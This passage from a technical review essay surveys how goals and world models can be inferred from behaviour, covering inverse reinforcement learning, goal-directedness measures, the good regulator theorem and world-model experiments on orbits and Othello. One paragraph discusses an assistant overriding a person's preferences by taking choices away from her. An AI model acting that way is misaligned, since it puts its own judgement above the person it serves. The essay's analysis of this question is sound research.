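| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Planner learned from a near-rational start | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Planner learned with no such start | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The program in the last row learned from behaviour alone. It predicted moves better than any of the others, but its inferred rewards scored only 2.6 per cent for every kind of agent, which suggests that they captured little or nothing of what the agents wanted. The network seems to have fitted the behaviour using only the planner, as the theory of planner–reward pairs allows.

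Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighed this benefit. Their results support that conclusion only for agents without noise. When the agent was rational, an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-perfect rationality collected 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. For the noisily rational agent, the exact algorithm collected 8.7 per cent, while both learned planners collected more than 90. The exact algorithm averaged 71.9 per cent over all 12 agents, less than either learned planner.

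Both methods that worked need more than observed behaviour. The first requires knowing what the agents want in some tasks, and the agents must have the same biases in the new tasks. The second requires the agents to be close enough to rational for the starting point to be a good guide. Without that starting point, the program could not distinguish the correct rewards from their reversal.

These were small simulations with no human data. By 2024, Skalse and Abate treated some error in the planner as unavoidable and asked how far a person's behaviour can depart from a standard model before the model leads to wrong conclusions about what she wants.

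### Using people's judgements about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in some of the assumptions that people already use to judge each other. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour.

Suppose the woman who eats salad in company and cake when alone often says afterwards that she shouldn't have had the cake, but never says this about the salad. If we assume that people usually regret real mistakes, we can infer that eating the cake was a mistake and eating the salad was not. Of the five accounts of her meals, only her friends' account that she wants to eat healthily but gives in when alone fits this. The indifferent and greedy accounts contain no mistakes, the double negative makes every meal a mistake, and the reversed account makes the salad the mistake.

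If the assumption is false, the conclusion can be wrong. She may talk about regret because she thinks people expect it, and an assistant that believed her would keep cake from someone who wants it. We could add an assumption about when people are sincere, but that would also be a judgement from outside the data.

Even if an assistant knows the woman's correct reward function, it may not know how to help her. If she makes mistakes, her own choices earn less reward than perfect choices would, so an assistant that only maximises her reward function has a reason to take the choice away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an assistant overrides someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where she acts against her own reward function, for example by showing her an advertisement that manipulates her into buying something. But they admit that, by this definition, failing to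 make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. Their model cannot yet represent the value of making one's own decisions.

### Reading the goal from the mechanism

Two agents may reach the same action by different calculations. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may be trying to win money, because she infers from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to flatter Bob by letting him win, because she judges from his confidence that she will probably lose.

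The two goals are exact opposites, but both explain the call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when the estimate is high or when it is low. This would give us evidence about the planner that we can't get from her behaviour in this hand.

But someone still has to interpret the procedure. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might represent something else, and a brain has no labels. If we misread a signal for losing as a signal for winning, we infer the opposite goal. Looking inside therefore replaces an assumption about rationality with one about what the internal parts represent.

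### When is a goal a better description than a mechanism?

These methods all assume that the system has a goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) instead ask whether it is useful to describe a system as having one. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. A stone's fall is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

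Orseau and colleagues compare two groups of hypotheses. A device reacts directly to its inputs, while an agent chooses actions to achieve a goal, with some mistakes. If the two groups start out equally probable, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where M_g and M_d are the average probabilities that agents and devices give to the observed actions. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The devices reacted to whatever was in front of them and to their own last move. The agents wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table converts the published probabilities into bits, and the group with fewer bits is the more probable one.

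| Behaviour | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turning at each wall | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to reach such an inaccessible balloon. The triangle that changed its mind has an agent score of 44 bits if goals can change, but with a fixed goal the score rises to 133 bits and the triangle looks like a device.

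A constant policy looks like a device in this test. Suppose the triangle always tries to move up, and spends 5 steps moving and 20 pushing against a wall. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, describing this behavior as a device's takes about 17 bits. Describing it as an agent's takes about 30 bits or more, because pushing against a wall never brings a balloon closer, so all 20 pushes count as mistakes.

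The test permits only four goals, which excludes a reward for doing exactly what the system did. If we allow every computable goal, agents and devices become hard to separate, because any agent is also a device. A device can contain a program that pursues the goal, and this adds only a fixed number of bits. Penalizing devices for running time separates them, but then everything may look like an agent, because this scheme doesn't penalize agents for planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of an agent's goal twice to compensate.

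Whether this works depends on how the device's running time is penalized. Consider a device with a 1,000-bit program that takes 2^20 steps, and a goal of the same length that rewards copying the device. The goal's penalty is 2,000 bits. Under the variant speed prior that counts a program's length once, the device's penalty is 1,020 bits, so the device is strongly favored. Schmidhuber's original speed prior counts length twice, which raises the device's penalty to 2,020 bits and leaves the trivial goal slightly favored.

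### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. They use the noisy-rational policy π_β and choose the β that gives the best predictions. For a single choice among n options and a utility function U, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

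Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores behaviour against a possible goal. For example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, its score for wanting cheese is 1 bit, the highest possible. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is 0.28 bits.

Now suppose the mouse always goes right, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so assuming it wants cheese gives no better predictions than guessing, and the score is zero. But the same mouse scores one bit for the goal of being on the right-hand side. A constant policy can therefore score as aimless or perfectly goal-directed, depending on which outcomes we consider.

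The choice of variables also determines whether we can rule out a reward for doing whatever the system did. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if goals can be about the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. They avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as the state of the world. This is harder for a system whose actions are most of what we can observe. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not tell us much.

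Reversed goals remain a problem because β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that they could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. This would identify a mouse that avoids cheese, but only by assuming that systems usually succeed at what they want.

A low score does not show that a system has no goal. We may have measured the wrong variables, or the goal may be too easy. In a test on a small grid, the score of a perfect policy fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, because more policies would have done well by accident. The score also applies only to the situations that the system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places.

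A third proposal uses description length directly, defining a goal as something that compresses a policy across many environments. For example, if an agent always finds the exit of a maze, the short description "reach the exit" captures its policy however large the maze is, while a lookup table for the same policy grows with the maze.

Low complexity may be a sign of a goal, but it can't be enough to establish one, because "always take action A" is shorter than almost any goal. An agent following that rule does nothing to make sure it can keep taking action A if something gets in the way, which is a reason to doubt that taking action A is its goal. An agent that wants to leave a maze, by contrast, will look for another route when one is blocked. This suggests testing how a system responds to obstacles, and requiring its goal to concern something beyond its own next action.

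### Goals and errors in language models

When a language model fails at a task, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be unable to achieve it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 measure of goal-directedness by Tom Everitt and colleagues that accounts for a model's relevant abilities. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness differs from overall performance and is fairly consistent across tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague, the agent is uncertain or several agents interact. Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that behaviour reveals less about an agent's goals when the agent's internal model of the world differs from the real environment.

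Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for such differences when they studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved through grids towards a goal. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

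This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the four moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so even an arbitrary wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were right on the reconstructed grid, compared with 86.9 per cent on the real one. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they have not yet shown that the model uses the particular signals they decoded.

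The results of another of their tests are ambiguous between planner and reward. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids with no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

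We could describe this as a small reward for keys or as a habit that interferes with reaching the goal, and the moves fit both descriptions. We could try to separate them by making the detour longer. A noisily rational agent that values keys should give them up as the detour grows, while a habit might persist. But a habit could also weaken with distance, so the test would still depend on an assumption about the planner.

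## Does competent behaviour show that a system has a real world model?

Arghal and colleagues decoded a language model's internal activity to look for a representation of its surroundings. Other researchers have tried to avoid needing such access by proving that any system that behaves well enough must contain a model of its world. How much such a proof establishes depends on how it defines a model, and the best-known theorem uses a definition under which even a constant counts as one.

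### A regulator that never moves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, such as thermostats, that respond to a changing system. The regulator sees the system's state S and gives a response R, and together S and R determine an outcome Z. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that the outcome is as predictable as it can be. A regulator can therefore be good even if nobody wants the outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats the example of a thermostat that would count as good because it reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit.

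To prove this, suppose the regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make Z more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. In one example with three equally likely states, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose its response in one of them gets one outcome with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. Replacing the coin toss with the response that leads to the more common outcome makes that outcome certain and reduces the entropy to zero.

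A good regulator can therefore mix responses only when they lead to the same outcome, and then the mixing is pointless. In the simplest good regulator, the state fixes the response:

$$R = h(S)$$

Conant and Ashby call a regulator of the form h(S) a model of the system S, but h can be a constant function. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest good regulator keeps the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. This regulator counts as a model under the definition but contains no information about the hole. Thobani adds that the proof shows only that some good regulator has the form h(S), not that every good regulator does.

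Control theorists later proved a stronger result, the internal model principle. It defines an internal model as a controller whose states correspond one-to-one to states of the outside world, and which runs without outside correction while regulation is succeeding. The one-to-one requirement rules out a model that never changes. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring can meet this definition, because each height of the ground under the wheel gives the spring a different length. But the spring doesn't predict the road ahead, and on Thobani's account a model has to make predictions that an agent can use. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* instead treats the model as an observer's interpretation of the regulator, and accepts that the model may be trivial.

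### When a regulator has to store a model

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) first extends the theorem to regulators that can't observe the system directly. The simplest optimal ones behave as if they first calculated the probability of each state and then acted on those probabilities alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this to outcomes that are partly random. But a regulator can behave this way without calculating any probabilities, so Wentworth looked for conditions under which it has to store them.

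In his set-up, the regulator receives information in two rounds. It keeps only a summary, M, of the first round, X. The second round, Y, determines which decision the regulator faces, and it then uses M and Y to choose an action.

Suppose a woman hears a weather forecast in the morning and writes herself a note. In the evening, she can buy a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains the next day. If the ticket always costs 50 cents, she only has to write "buy" or "don't buy". If the price could be anything, she has to write down the probability of rain, because forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent call for different decisions when the price is 35 cents. She doesn't need anything else in the note, such as the forecaster's name.

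The proof uses the same reasoning. If two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's state, some later decision has a different best answer for each value, so M must distinguish them. If they imply the same probabilities, every later decision has the same best answer for both, so the smallest adequate M treats them alike. M therefore encodes exactly the probabilities P(S|X). It can be constant only if X is uninformative about the state, in which case a constant is correct.

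This result assumes that the regulator decides optimally, information arrives in stages, storage is penalised, and the later decisions are varied enough. Without the storage penalty, the regulator could keep the whole of X and work out each answer from the raw record. If it always faced the same decision, M could contain just an instruction. The result concerns only the information in M, so it doesn't show that the regulator plans.

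### The agent structure problem

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) asks whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, a broader question that he credits to Scott Garrabrant and Wentworth. He uses "agent-like behaviour" to mean reliably steering the world towards some outcomes in many different environments. He uses "agent-like structure" to mean a world model, a planning module that uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select among those results.

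Altair filters a large class of policies. He runs each policy in every environment for a certain time and discards those that perform badly. This isn't enough, because for any policy that does well, a giant table could list the same action for each sequence of observations. He therefore also discards policies whose descriptions exceed a certain length. With ten possible observations at each step, a table covering 20 steps needs 10^20 rows, so even a generous limit excludes it. If a short program can generate the table, that program may survive the filter, and the question is then what structure the program has.

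The limit on policy length can't be too low, because a ten-line program won't do well in a complicated world. Altair sets it no lower than the length of a policy that really is an agent.

The environments also have to vary. In a maze without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always finds the exit, although it has no map and does not plan. If the class includes mazes with loops, the same policy can circle a block of walls forever without reaching the goal.

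Altair hopes for a theorem that gives a policy's minimum amount of agent structure from its length, running time and performance. Ideally, this minimum would approach the maximum as policies run longer, perform better and have less room for lookup tables. He does not yet call this a conjecture, because nobody has defined "amount of agent structure" precisely enough for the statement to be true or false. Some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and he would find a proof of that equally exciting.

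### What robust automata have in common

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a small result of this kind. It uses an infinite sequence of environments, each extending the one before. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over all pairs of starting state and goal. One policy is more robust than another if its performance grows faster in the long run.

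Consider a policy that has a finite table of inputs and actions, and takes a default action for every other input. Each input includes the starting state and the goal, so the table can mention only a finite number of pairs, C. For all other pairs, the policy takes the default action from beginning to end. Therefore, in every environment,

$$\text{performance of the table} \le C + \text{performance of the default action}$$

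A table that lists 1,000 pairs can have at most 1,000 more successes than a constant policy, which always does the same thing, whether the environment has 2,000 pairs or 2 billion. So a policy that is more robust than every constant policy can't be a table.

The proof also assumes that each policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time and chooses an action based on its final state. If the policy isn't a table, at least two actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. The machine can process arbitrarily long inputs only by revisiting states. For each of these two actions, it must therefore have a loop that it can repeat any number of times before ending in a state that gives that action. In the automaton for a table, the loops lead only to the default action.

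The post counts these as two distinct cycles, but a single cycle can produce both actions. For example, an automaton that switches between two states with each symbol it reads can take one action for inputs of even length and another for inputs of odd length. The structure that the theorem guarantees can therefore be as simple as a test of whether the input's length is odd or even, which the post acknowledges is far from an agent. The theorem also does not cover environments in which some constant action is as robust as any policy. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which have additional memory.

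### Recovering a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result. It defines a world model as an approximation to the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Its theorem shows how an observer can work out these probabilities from an agent's choices alone.

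The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and that its transition probabilities don't change. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem also assumes a limit on the agent's regret, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

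Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky button opens a door, and the true probability, p, is 0.3. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways, both of which involve pressing the button ten times:

- It can start with action a, and then the door must open at most k times.
- It can start with action b, and then the door must open more than k times.

The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its first action is a bet on which result is more likely. The observer repeats the question for different values of k.

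| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | b |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | a |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a |

An optimal agent switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates p as 3/10. With only ten presses, the estimate is rough, because the agent would switch at the same point for any p from about 0.26 to 0.35. More presses narrow the range. The agent only has to bet well, and the observer never sees the button pressed.

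An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its regret restricts how far off it can be. N presses require a goal of depth 2N + 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate p̂ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For p = 0.3 and 1,000 presses, the error is at most 0.014 for an optimal agent and at most 0.046 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. The reconstruction can therefore be accurate even when the agent fails often, as long as its failure rate stays below 1 for very deep goals.

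Rare events can be missing from the recovered model. If an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a fall, an optimal agent bets on "no falls" unless the goal involves at least 693 attempts. With fewer attempts, it makes the same bets as an agent that cannot fall.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in small environments.

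### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method can recover a world model from such agents' choices. Suppose one button opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The best choice would be the same if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01. We can infer from an agent's choice which button is more likely to work, but we can't put a useful limit on either probability. An agent can therefore be optimal at every one-step goal without a world model.

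This contrast also explains why multi-step goals are so informative. They let the observer compare a single uncertain event with many repetitions of it, much as an observer can learn a probability by varying the price of the rain ticket but not from one fixed price.

### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the true state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent may randomise, the observer looks for the point where action a becomes more likely than action b. This works only if δ is below 1/2, because an agent that always chooses between the two bets by tossing a fair coin gets at least half of the best possible success rate and reveals nothing.

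The limit on the error is now

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

where N is again the number of attempts. With p = 0.3, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.4, this gives 0.030, compared with 0.019 for an agent that never randomises.

The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right place and press the button as often as necessary, without noticing that it has done so. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, the bet.

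Cifuentes points out that the conclusion would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes. If all observations were the same, every policy would do equally well, so an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the proof, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. When p is 0.3, one success (0.3) is less likely than three failures in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240). These two choices alone tell the observer that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. With goals of this kind, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than before.

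### What the theorem leaves open about the inside

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The difference is large because the proof needs only the agent's bets. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 attempts for each, a table of 200,000 one-bit answers, or 25 kilobytes, would contain every bet the observer needs. A system that looked up its first action in this table and then moved at random would be optimal for all of these goals. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the system, but the system could not use them to find a short route anywhere.

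An agent that is competent at every goal up to a large depth can't rely on such a small table. The number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table of the right answers would soon be too long for any physical system. Altair's filter discards tables for the same reason. But this argument about length isn't part of the theorem and has to be added to it. It shows that the agent probably does some kind of calculation, but not which kind.

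The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues address the third case, deriving a world model from a policy and a goal. If an agent ignores the observer's instructions and pursues something else, its first actions no longer reflect its answer to the observer's question, and the estimates may be meaningless.

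Even a perfect set of transition probabilities may not be enough to answer every "what if?" question. If two variables change in the same step, the probabilities are usually compatible with either one causing the other. An agent can achieve every goal in its present environment without knowing which is the cause, but it may need that knowledge if someone changes how the environment works.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

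Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether accurate prediction leads to a deeper model. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. They recorded each planet's position at regular intervals and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that the transformer could predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

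Newton's law states that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. They trained it further on orbits from our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same number of examples.

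They then trained the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it summarised the predictions of the method that received the true state.

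Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test that didn't depend on forces. They made 100 small data sets in which the answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They trained a copy of the model on each data set and tested the copies on new cases. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

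One objection is that the main simulation gave the model little chance to learn about mass. The planets were at most a thousandth as heavy as our Sun and did not pull on one another, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. Vafa and colleagues anticipated this and trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal their masses. The results were just as poor, and the formula for the force was again wrong.

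The researchers found the same pattern in the board game Othello. After training on 20 million games, several kinds of network nearly always predicted legal moves. The researchers then gave each network small tasks whose answers depended only on the board. They measured whether it gave the same answer for different move sequences that led to the same board, and whether it gave different answers for different boards. Both measures are necessary because a network that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score on the first. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play legally had not taught the network to base its answers on the board.

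When Vafa and colleagues trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. The network had kept enough information to determine the legal next moves but had lost some other information about the board.

These results don't contradict the extraction theorem. The orbit model predicts positions but has no actions or goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The two groups also mean different things by a world model. Richens and colleagues require only accurate probabilities for what happens next, and by that standard the orbit model does very well. Vafa and colleagues require what the model has learned about the underlying state to carry over to new tasks.

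### Ellipses or forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of how it received its data. Dividing coordinates into 7,000 bins hides which bins are neighbours, so the network has to learn the geometry of space from scratch. They found that a linear readout of the original model's codes for the bins explained only about 86 per cent of the variation in position, and that the points of a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds in those codes.

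They trained new transformers on exact coordinates instead. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely solved this. The networks then predicted orbits more accurately than those that used bins.

The networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they were given. Liu and colleagues searched the networks' internal activity for signals that matched either the force on the planet or the shape of its ellipse. The table shows how much of the variation the best linear readout explained.

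| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last 2 | 99.9% | about 90% | less accurate |
| The last 100 | about 90% | 99.8% | more accurate |

With a long record of past positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse to them and continues along it, as Johannes Kepler did. With only two positions, it has too little of the curve to do this easily, and it calculates something very close to Newton's force. This is consistent with Wentworth's argument about storage. A transformer with a long record can go back to the raw data at every step, so it doesn't need to reduce the past to a compact physical state.

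The reply is weaker as evidence that transformers discover Newton's law. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, every star has the same mass, so the planet's position alone determines its acceleration. In the original experiment, the stars' masses differed by a factor of up to ten, and two positions would not be enough to tell a heavy star from a light one. Even if a readout can find a signal in the network, the network may not use that signal on a new task, and Liu and colleagues did not report repeating the test with small data sets. They acknowledge that their method finds only quantities researchers already know to look for.

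It is also unclear whether the network with the ellipses learned the wrong thing. In both groups' simulations, planets don't pull on one another, so each path is an exact ellipse, and fitting an ellipse works for every orbit in the data. It would fail if planets disturbed one another's paths or if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. Training on orbits like these would be a stronger test of whether a network can learn Newton's law from prediction alone.
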